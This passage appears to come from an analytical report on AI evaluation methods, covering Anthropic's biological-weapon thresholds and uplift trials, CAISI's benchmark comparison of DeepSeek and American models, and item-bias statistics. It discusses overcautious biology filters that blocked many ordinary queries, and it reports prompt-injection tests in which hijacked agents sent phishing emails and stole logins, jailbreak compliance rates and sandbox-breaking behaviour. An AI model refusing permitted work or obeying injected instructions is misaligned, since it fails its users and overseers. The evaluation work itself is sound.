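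Anthropic gave Opus 4 five attempts at the virology tasks, which produced the most worrying scores. That is sensible if an attacker could tell which attempt had worked. On a separate set of questions about engineering harmless organisms, the model averaged 0.45, but it reached 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic relied on the average for these questions, reasoning that an attacker would not know which answer was right. The same model can therefore score above or below a threshold depending on how many attempts count, and testers should justify the number of attempts by what an attacker could check.

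### How Anthropic judged its 2026 models

Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons and closely resembles the old Level 3 threshold. CB-2 covers models that could replace rare experts in developing new weapons.

Anthropic was unsure whether Opus 4 had CB-1 capabilities. It now treats its leading models as having them, without claiming to have proved it. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident whether the model passed the CB-1 threshold. The harder judgments concern CB-2.

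Those judgments depend heavily on experts. In June Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It also placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. The biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 gave it a median uplift score of 2, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. With so few raters, replacing one could change the overall result.

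The plans that people write with these models have improved. According to hugobowne's summary of the April 2026 system card, in *Section 2*, participants in a virology trial averaged 4.3 critical errors with Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6. In November, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in two team exercises. In one, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said so in the other. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided that the model was below CB-2.

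The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quoted these results and agreed with the decision, but reasonably asked what higher number would have changed it. With Opus 4, outsiders could see that 2.53 was below the threshold of 2.8 and argue about where the threshold should be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists an update to the threshold for new weapons, so outsiders now have to follow a changing threshold as well as one without a number.

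A result below CB-2 no longer means lighter safeguards either. Anthropic released the November model in two versions (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. In July, Anthropic had also placed Opus 5 between the two thresholds, but gave it only the same Level 3 protections as Opus 4.8. Yet thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, found it marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology and asked why Fable needed stricter filters. Anthropic's explanation was that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and misjudged the scope of tasks. A virology score does not capture these weaknesses, though both could matter in a long project.

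### From a written plan to an attack

Ho and Berg (2025) published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* soon after the release of Opus 4. Kane's step-by-step method helps to answer their question. Anthropic had to infer a skill from performance on the test tasks, then real-world ability from that skill, and then the risk of an attack from that ability.

Partial credit makes it harder to infer skill from a task score. Participants with Opus 4 earned 63% on average for plans that contained critical errors, even though one such error can make a whole plan fail. The trial also tested several people on only one kind of task, so it gave little evidence of how the model would help with other tasks.

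In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some participants could use leading models from 2025, eventually including Opus 4, while others had only the internet. The researchers reported that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure appears to be an odds ratio, since accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Novices with models still beat experts on three of the four task sets that had an expert baseline.

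The researchers randomly assigned 47 participants to the two conditions, but the other ten alternated between them. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them. Testing only the model can therefore overstate how much it helps a novice, and testing it with novices can understate how much it would help someone who knew how to use it.

### What happened in the laboratory

All of these participants worked at a keyboard. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked without instruction on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77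 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with models did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

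Test scores would have suggested a larger effect. METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's o3, one of the models available to the participants, had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet people in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. Watching someone handle cells may teach things that text does not. Participants also had trouble getting correct answers from the models on the task that required DNA analysis.

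Forecasters had also expected more. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Hong and colleagues report that the survey's forecasts for the core tasks were 27% with AI and 12% without. The respondents overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. Developers draw on the same kinds of expertise when they decide what uplift would be dangerous, which is a reason to doubt the developers' estimates too.

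The trial does not show that the models were useless to an attacker. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warned against treating the result as a worst case. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared employees in a similar way but is too small to resolve the uncertainty. Hong and colleagues count it among studies with ten participants or fewer.

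The top of Hong and colleagues' interval, 2.62, is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. This does not show that Opus 4 was below the threshold, because Anthropic's ratio compares points for a written plan, while the laboratory ratio compares completed tasks. Small gains at each step could also compound. If an attack needed five independent steps and a model made success 1.42 times as likely at each, completing all five would become 5.8 times as likely. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this, since their estimated ratio for completing the three core tasks was 1.32, but three tasks may be too few for compounding to show.

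Manual laboratory skills may also matter less in future. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, leading models matched or beat experts, and a laboratory robot assembled DNA using a procedure that an OpenAI model wrote and ran. How well novices work by hand is a poor guide to what someone with such a robot could do, although few novices have one.

### From ability to risk

As with Astra, even a perfect measure of ability would not show how many people would attempt an attack or whether they could get the materials. A ratio also leaves out the original chance of success. Tripling a one-in-a-million chance adds two in a million, while tripling a 10% chance adds 20 percentage points.

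Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and it relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. The experts it surveyed generally thought that hands-on knowledge mattered, but some suspected that others overstated it as a barrier. Anthropic also acknowledged that written trials are much weaker stand-ins for real attacks, and said that, to be conservative, it kept a similar cut score for them. The link between test results and real-world uplift is the weakest in the argument, because the figures of 2.8 and 5 come from an analysis of hypothetical attacks and no laboratory study can confirm them.

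### How many tasks a cut score needs

Chance alone can put a dangerous model on the safe side of a cut score. Suppose a company clears any model that solves fewer than half of its test tasks, and a particular model's true success rate is 60%. The model should fail the gate, but it may have an unlucky run. With *n* independent tasks, the probability of a false clearance is

P(X < n/2) = Σ C(n, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every whole number k below n/2

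Here X is the number of tasks solved, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n. The probability is about 13% with 20 tasks and about 2% with 100.

The company could keep 20 tasks and lower the cut score, clearing only models that solved seven or fewer. The chance of falsely clearing this model would also fall to about 2%, but a safer model with a true success rate of 40% would set off a false alarm 58% of the time, up from 24%. With 100 tasks and the original cut score, the safer model would set off a false alarm only about 3% of the time, so adding tasks reduces both errors.

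These figures are correct only if the model's result on each task is independent of its results on the others. Test writers often draw several questions from one procedure, which breaks that independence. If the 100 tasks are 20 sets of five, and the model always solves or fails a whole set, the test has only 20 independent results and the risk of a false clearance is back at 13%.

Usually the tasks in a set are only partly related. If each set has *m* tasks and the correlation between them is ρ, the test is worth about

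n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. With sets of five and a correlation of 0.5, 100 tasks are worth about 33, and the company would falsely clear the model roughly one time in ten. A developer that reports only the number of tasks leaves outsiders unable to work this out.

Sample size was not the main weakness in at least one test of Opus 4, a set of 33 questions about biological weapons. If the model could truly beat experts on 80% of such questions, it would beat them on 17 or fewer of the 33 less than once in a thousand tries, assuming independent questions and reliable grading. Anthropic doubted the grading, and adding more questions with the same graders would not have made it more reliable.

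### Acting on "cannot rule out"

The main argument for Anthropic's rule is that a false clearance may be irreversible. A company can remove safeguards once better tests show that a model doesn't need them, but it can't recall stolen weights or undo an epidemic. Ho and Berg quote Anthropic as calling its decision on Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional". The company could count on reversing a mistaken decision only if the mistake was too much caution.

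The argument can be made precise. Let *p* be the probability that the model is above the threshold, L the expected loss from a false clearance, and C the cost of a false alarm. Safeguards are worth having when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

If the two errors are equally bad, the company should act only when *p* is above 50%. Judge Carr used that standard for Florida's diploma test. If a false clearance is 99 times as bad as the other error, the company should act whenever *p* is above 1%.

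The objection is that this burdens people without proof that the model endangers anyone. The burden is easiest to see in the stricter biology filters on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi estimated that all the model's filters together reacted to about 5% of ordinary queries, and called the range of blocked biology questions sometimes comically broad. In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers its protection just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If so,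 many of the earlier blocks had delayed researchers and students for no gain in safety.

A "cannot rule out" standard can also reward poor testing. A vague test rules out almost nothing, so a company that never improved its tests could justify restrictions indefinitely. No finite test can bring *p* to zero, so a rule that demanded certainty would restrict every model.

The inequality partly answers this objection. It requires an estimate of *p*, and a mere possibility is not enough when safeguards are burdensome. It also makes less burdensome safeguards easier to justify, which gives companies a reason to make their filters more precise. A model with safeguards should be compared with what users would otherwise have. thezvi defended Fable 5's filters by arguing that the realistic alternative was using the older Opus model all the time, not using Fable with fewer interruptions.

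Anthropic had good reason to be cautious with Opus 4, because the measured uplift was close to the cut score and one virology result was above the rule-in line. The public also got the model immediately. The later laboratory trial suggests that models of that generation gave novices only modest help, so Anthropic may well have raised a false alarm. That would not make the decision wrong, because the company had to choose before anyone had those results, and waiting for them without safeguards could have done far more harm than a false alarm.

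### What a low score depends on

A low score shows only that the testers did not get the model to do a task, so it supports a claim of safety only if they tried hard enough and tested the right things.

Several details in the system card leave some doubt about whether the tests drew out the models' full capabilities. In the uplift trial, Anthropic tested an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one, so the reassuring uplift figure of 1.70 may be too low. On one of the long virology tasks, the final models outscored the versions without safeguards, which Anthropic had used to avoid refusals. The company also ran the laboratory-research questions without search or specialist biology software, which a real attacker might have.

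Human participants can also underperform. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 40% of the people with AI models never uploaded an image for analysis, even though they were doing visual work such as judging the health of cells. But participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so lack of effort alone was not the obstacle. A determined attacker might use the same models more skilfully than the average participant.

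The evaluations also assume that the tests cover the relevant dangers. Anthropic ran no chemical-weapons tests of its own on Opus 4 and relied on outside partners for that risk. Its biological tests centred on plans, questions and particular tasks. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how AI agents can now carry out some biological design work on their own, and how experts can use them to try far more designs than before. A test that only measures how well a model advises a novice would miss that danger, however well the testers elicited the advice.

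How much evidence a pass provides depends on the strength of these assumptions. Suppose there is a 20% chance before testing that a model is above the threshold, and the tests wrongly flag 10% of the models below it. If the tests catch 90% of the models above the threshold, a pass lowers the chance to about 3%. If they catch only half because of poor elicitation or narrow coverage, a pass lowers it to about 12%. Neither pass would be enough to drop the safeguards for a company that considers a false clearance 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

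## The US government's comparison of DeepSeek with American models

Anthropic measured Opus 4 against fixed cut scores. When testers compare models from different developers, they also have to show that the test treats those models alike. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published such a comparison on 30 September 2025. CAISI concluded that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were worse than American ones in performance, cost and security, and critics accused it of bias. Educational testing has a standard statistical check for item bias, but it is hard to apply to AI models.

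### What CAISI tested and found

According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies. DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran downloaded weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's online service.

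The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. In December CAISI published scores for eight of the tests, as percentages of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
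| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, several languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

The American lead in these figures is measured from the best American model on each test, which was GPT-5 on five tests and Opus 4 on three. V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight tests and Opus 4 on three. The scores support a claim about the two countries' leading models, but they don't show that American models in general were better.

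The gap was wider on security. CAISI tested agents, models that act through software tools, by hiding malicious instructions in the material they worked with. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow those instructions. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting forbidden answers, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

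CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. According to Ticong, V3.1 agreed with such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. The gap was two or three percentage points in English and nine or ten in Chinese.

One American model performed about as well as V3.1 and cost 35% less on average. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the model as GPT-5-mini.

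### The decisions it informed

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek was advice about which models to adopt, so it fits the definition of a gating evaluation only loosely. CAISI had no say in whether DeepSeek released its models, because anyone could already download them, and NIST named no ban, purchase or licence that depended on the results. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the findings, which NIST presented as a warning to application developers, consumers and the government. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

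Other arrangements could tie such tests more closely to formal decisions. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. By October 2026, Chinese models also faced possible bans in the United States, but The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) linked these to allegations of distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's output. CAISI's benchmarks do not measure distillation.

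The critics are suspicious partly because of who ran the test. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) drew attention to the description of Chinese models as "adversary AI". The centre has since changed its name. Its current duties, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary testing agreements with developers, assessing adversaries' systems and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", where SI stands for super intelligence. An organisation with that last duty has a stake in the comparison's result, which is a good reason to examine its methods closely but doesn't make the scores wrong.

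### Later evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI's later results were more mixed for Chinese developers. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI found that it still trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 at cybersecurity and software tasks that require an agent.

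CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). By then the cost finding had reversed. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model chosen for comparison, on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The finding on hijacking did not hold for every Chinese model either. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, no publicly available attack hijacked GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American models. The 2025 result for DeepSeek's models was therefore a poor guide to Chinese models as a group. GLM-5.2 still answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models,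 and it never refused in a set of ten tasks that asked for help developing working cyberattacks.

CAISI tested Kimi K3 later that month with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two strongest models. Because two governments ran these tests together, the gap in cybersecurity is less likely to be an American invention, although the institutes used the same benchmarks and are close partners.

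### Comparison models and safeguards

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the 2025 evaluation a political attack on open AI. Hartford makes open models, including deliberately uncensored ones, and so also has a stake in the argument. One objection was that CAISI had not compared DeepSeek with other open models, such as Llama or Mistral, or with early American models. This is overstated, because CAISI did include the open model gpt-oss, but there is a related weakness in the security results. All the DeepSeek models were open-weight, while three of the four American models were closed, so users can reach them only through a service the developer controls. A gap between the two groups could come from the developers' countries or from whether the models were open or closed. The average that NIST announced for the American models does not separate these two explanations.

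By 2026 CAISI was explaining more of its choices. For the cost comparison with V4, it excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text that developers charge for), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Stating the rule is better than leaving the choice unexplained, because critics can apply a different rule and see whether the conclusion changes.

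It is harder to settle how safeguards should be treated. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and they can also add filters that block requests or answers. When CAISI tested capability in the GLM-5.2 assessment, it turned off the American models' filters so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. It left the filters on when it tested safeguards because the public gets the models that way. It added no filters to the Chinese models because people who host the weights themselves would get none. All the models kept the refusals their developers had trained into them.

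CAISI's reasoning is sound for a company choosing a model to build on, since the company would receive one product with filters and the other without. But it does not show which developer trained its model better. To show that, CAISI would have to test the American models with their filters off too, or put the same filter around every model. Hartford recommends that anyone building on an open model add a separate filter anyway, so testing that combination would be a fairer guide to what a careful company would deploy.

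Both sets of results may understate the risk of deliberate misuse of open models. CAISI notes that people can remove the refusals from an open-weight model altogether, so a test that uses only prompts gives a lower bound on how easily they could misuse it.

Hartford also complained that the evaluation did not clearly separate the risk of using DeepSeek's app from the risk of running the model's weights on one's own computer. The app sends users' data to servers in China, while running the weights locally sends nothing. CAISI did not test the Chinese companies' own services in 2026, and it warned that results there might differ, especially for security and safeguards. Its scores are therefore weak evidence about the app.

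### The political questions

CAISI's duties include assessing malign foreign influence through adversaries' AI, which is why it asked about Chinese government narratives. Hartford objected that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias.

Whether that is a flaw depends on the construct the test is meant to measure. The result is useful to a newspaper that wants to know whether a model repeats Chinese state claims. Ticong points out that CAISI ran the weights itself, so the pattern must come from the model and not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. But the result is much less useful to a school that wants a politically reliable model, because a model that repeated another government's falsehoods could still score well. As a way to rank models on general political accuracy, the test leaves out part of what Messick calls the construct. CAISI could fix this by adding false claims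 that other governments promote, including the US government.

The language of the questions also affects the results. When CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking on a larger set of political questions, its answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese but 7% in English, so an English-only test would have missed most of this agreement.

### Item bias and the Mantel–Haenszel check

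To look for item bias, testers usually match members of the two groups by their overall scores. Suppose that among matched models, 80% of the American models pass a certain task and 50% of the Chinese models do. The odds of passing are 80 to 20, or 4, for the American models and 50 to 50, or 1, for the Chinese ones, so the odds ratio is 4 ÷ 1 = 4. If the task were equally hard for American and Chinese models of equal ability, the ratio would be about 1.

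The Mantel–Haenszel check, named after two American statisticians, extends this to test takers of every level. Testers sort them into bands by overall score, compare the groups within each band, and combine the results:

odds ratio = Σ(AₖDₖ / Nₖ) ÷ Σ(BₖCₖ / Nₖ)

Of the Nₖ models in band *k*, Aₖ American models pass the task and Bₖ fail it, while Cₖ Chinese models pass and Dₖ fail. Educational Testing Service, a large American test maker, generally treats a ratio above about 1.9 as a large difference if it is also statistically clear, so a ratio of 4 would lead to a review.

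The reviewers then have to find out why the groups differ. If a software task's instructions assume knowledge of an American tax form, the difference is unrelated to what the test is meant to measure, and the reviewers should rewrite the task. If the task requires tracing a fault through a large program, the American models may be better at a skill that belongs in a software test. In that case, removing the task would bring the groups' scores closer together but make the test less valid.

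In CAISI's 2025 figures, DeepSeek's V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss were roughly matched, averaging 68% and 65% over the eight benchmarks in the table. The odds ratio was 1.6 in favour of V3.1 on SWE-Bench Verified and 1.5 in favour of gpt-oss on Cybench. Most likely, V3.1 was better at fixing software and gpt-oss was better at hacking challenges. Because the comparison has only one model from each country, it cannot show whether these differences are between the countries or only between the two products.

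The check compares each task with the rest of the test, so it can't detect a bias that affects every task equally. For example, if all the political questions concern Chinese government claims, none will stand out from the others.

### Too few models to compare

School examiners can run this check on thousands of pupils. If 200 American and 200 Chinese models were tested on the task in the example, a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 2.6 to 6.2. With ten models from each country, it would run from about 0.55 to 29, so the data would be consistent with a strong bias against the Chinese models, no bias, or a moderate bias in their favour. CAISI used results from 35 models for its 2026 estimates. Dividing these by country and then into bands of similar ability would leave a handful in each band.

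A matched comparison would have to leave out the strongest American models, which determine the size of the lead, because there would be no Chinese models to match them with. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260, while DeepSeek V4, the best Chinese model CAISI had tested by then, scored 800.

Many of the models are also closely related. R1-0528 is an update of R1, so a behavior that DeepSeek trained into one may well appear in the other. The formula for related tasks in a bioweapons test also applies to related models. If the results of three versions have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, they provide as much evidence as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15, independent models.

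Prompts and tools can create score differences between developers' models that don't reflect ability. CAISI ran its mathematics benchmarks with a prompt written by Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. On those benchmarks, GLM-5.2 scored within three percentage points of each of the three American models in the comparison. Leaving out the prompt could have turned this near tie into a clear American lead.

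CAISI tried to prevent such problems by giving every model the same basic agent software and computing budget on tasks that needed an agent. It also used the settings the Chinese developers recommended. But identical tools may suit some models better than others. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified were lower than other evaluators' scores, which it attributes to its prompt, agent software and budget.

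To check that it had set up the Chinese models properly, CAISI reproduced scores their developers had reported. For V4 it used GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The matching score is good evidence that the model was running correctly, but GPQA-Diamond doesn't test the agent software. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 most clearly on tasks that depend on that software, such as hacking and rewriting programs.

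### Leaked test questions

Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a fifth of a test's tasks and can solve half of the rest. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%, while an equally able model whose developer kept the test out of its training data will score 50%.

Contamination can also make the Mantel–Haenszel check flag valid tasks as biased. Suppose two groups of models each average 70%. The first saw half of the tasks in training and passes 90% of those and 50% of the rest. The second saw none of the tasks and passes 70% of each half. On the tasks that neither group saw, the odds ratio is 2.3 in favour of the second group, so the check would flag those tasks as biased against the first group, even though they are the only ones that measure it correctly.

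CAISI used private tests partly to avoid this. It noted that on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. On CAISI's tests, V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified, 16 points on PortBench (CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language), and 17 points on a largely private test of abstract reasoning.

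Training on leaked questions could explain that pattern, but PortBench may also separate strong models from weak ones better than the older SWE-Bench Verified does. In CAISI's results, V4 fell from 74% on SWE-Bench Verified to 44% on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar overall ability, fell further, from 73% to 41%, while the stronger GPT-5.5 fell only from 81% to 78%. Contamination may have helped V4, but these scores do not show that it helped Chinese models more than American ones.

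Hartford objected to private benchmarks because outsiders cannot reproduce them. The objection is fair, since outsiders also cannot check hidden tasks for bias. Secrecy may also protect the test better against some developers than others. CAISI queries OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, so its questions pass through computers outside its control, but it runs open-weight Chinese models on cloud servers it manages. A government that wants to keep a test private should make sure that nobody can train on the questions, although this arrangement does not mean that anyone has.

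CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked those on which V4 happened to do badly. But a set chosen in advance can still favour the skills that American developers have worked on most.

### Item response theory and the eight-month gap

The estimate that V4 was eight months behind comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test takers' ability and the difficulty of each question together. A pupil who solves six hard problems may be better than one who solves eight easy ones, and the method takes account of that. CAISI uses the simplest version:

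pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that model *i* solves task *j*, θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. When ability is 1.39 higher than difficulty, the odds are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole table of results, then converts ability to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800, which was 199 points below Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 had about three times V4's odds of solving a given task.

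The formula has no term for a model's developer or country. It assumes there is no item bias, meaning that each task is equally difficult for all models of the same ability. A task with an odds ratio of 4 between matched groups would behave as if it were 241 points harder for one of them, which is more than the gap between V4 and Opus 4.6. One such task among hundreds would have little effect, but many biased against the same group would lower that group's estimated ability without any sign of a problem.

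The formula also assumes that a single ability explains the results and that every task is equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. V4's results fit the first assumption poorly. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks but lost to it by 14 points on cybersecurity. CAISI gave equal weight to mathematics, cybersecurity, software, science and abstract reasoning, and different weights would have produced a different gap. CAISI said it chose this version of the method because it was simple and predicted results well. Good prediction is useful, but a single number can predict average scores well without showing that two models are good at different things.

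Two papers from 2026 give further reasons for caution. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper by researchers in the United States and China, lists small samples of models and broken statistical assumptions among the problems of applying such methods to AI. It adds that researchers using a statistical model that assumes a single ability should first check that one ability does drive the answers. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) cites simulations in which small or clustered samples of models made estimates of task quality and model rankings unstable. CAISI's 35 models are a small sample, and they cluster by developer.

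Costa cites CAISI's fixed agent software, fixed budgets and unpublished tasks as good design. Comparing models over time is harder. An eight-month gap means that a new Chinese model matches an American one from eight months earlier, so the scale has to stay consistent as new tests replace old ones. Costa examined seven models that had been tested on both the old and new versions of a METR test, and found that the differences between them were about 21% larger on the new version. Reliably detecting a 10% distortion would require about 31 models tested on both versions.

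Other measurements of the gap differ from CAISI's, as expected if the choice of tasks matters this much. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI's chart showed the American lead widening, while an index from Artificial Analysis showed it holding steady. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that in July UK AISI put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Business Times reported an October estimate that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark. These estimates don't refute CAISI's figure for V4, because they cover different models and a percentage gap on one benchmark can't be converted into months. But they make "eight months" a poor basis for any decision that would change if the true gap were four months.

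CAISI's method is good enough to show that the best American models were ahead, because they also led on most of the separate benchmarks, public and private, but it can't show that the tests were free of bias. To check for bias, outsiders need to know which models passed which tasks, and CAISI's published tables give only totals for each benchmark. The position paper's researchers have collected more than 10.7 million individual answers from 444 models, which shows that sharing such data is practical. CAISI could publish the same data for its private tests, with a code number in place of each task, so that others could look for biased tasks without the questions leaking.

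## Joint government testing across languages, and who can get access

A test in one language can miss what a model does in another, as CAISI's political questions showed. Several governments have been learning together how to test models in many languages.

Their work concerns access, one of Kunnan's five criteria. In a gating evaluation, access can be limited in different ways for the model, the evaluator and the developer. A model has access to a task if the language, format and tools let it show its ability. An evaluator has access to a model if it can test the right version before the release decision. A developer has access to a test if it can enter its model and afford the cost.

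### The joint exercises

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government AI institutes. Its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US, UK and Singapore led a pilot on a single model before the network first met. The network reported this in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, under its old name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

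Every member except the United States took part in the second and third exercises. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the third, which tested agents and had two strands.

| | Second exercise | Third: fraud and data leaks | Third: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | One closed, one open-weight | Two open-source |
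| Languages | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu | The same, without Cantonese and Malay but with Hindi | Not varied |
| Tasks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 per language | 119 |

The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test, and no model's release depended on the results. Except for the hacking strand, the exercises tested safeguards (whether a model refuses or avoids harmful actions) rather than capabilities. But translation can distort a capability test in the same ways.

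### Differences between languages

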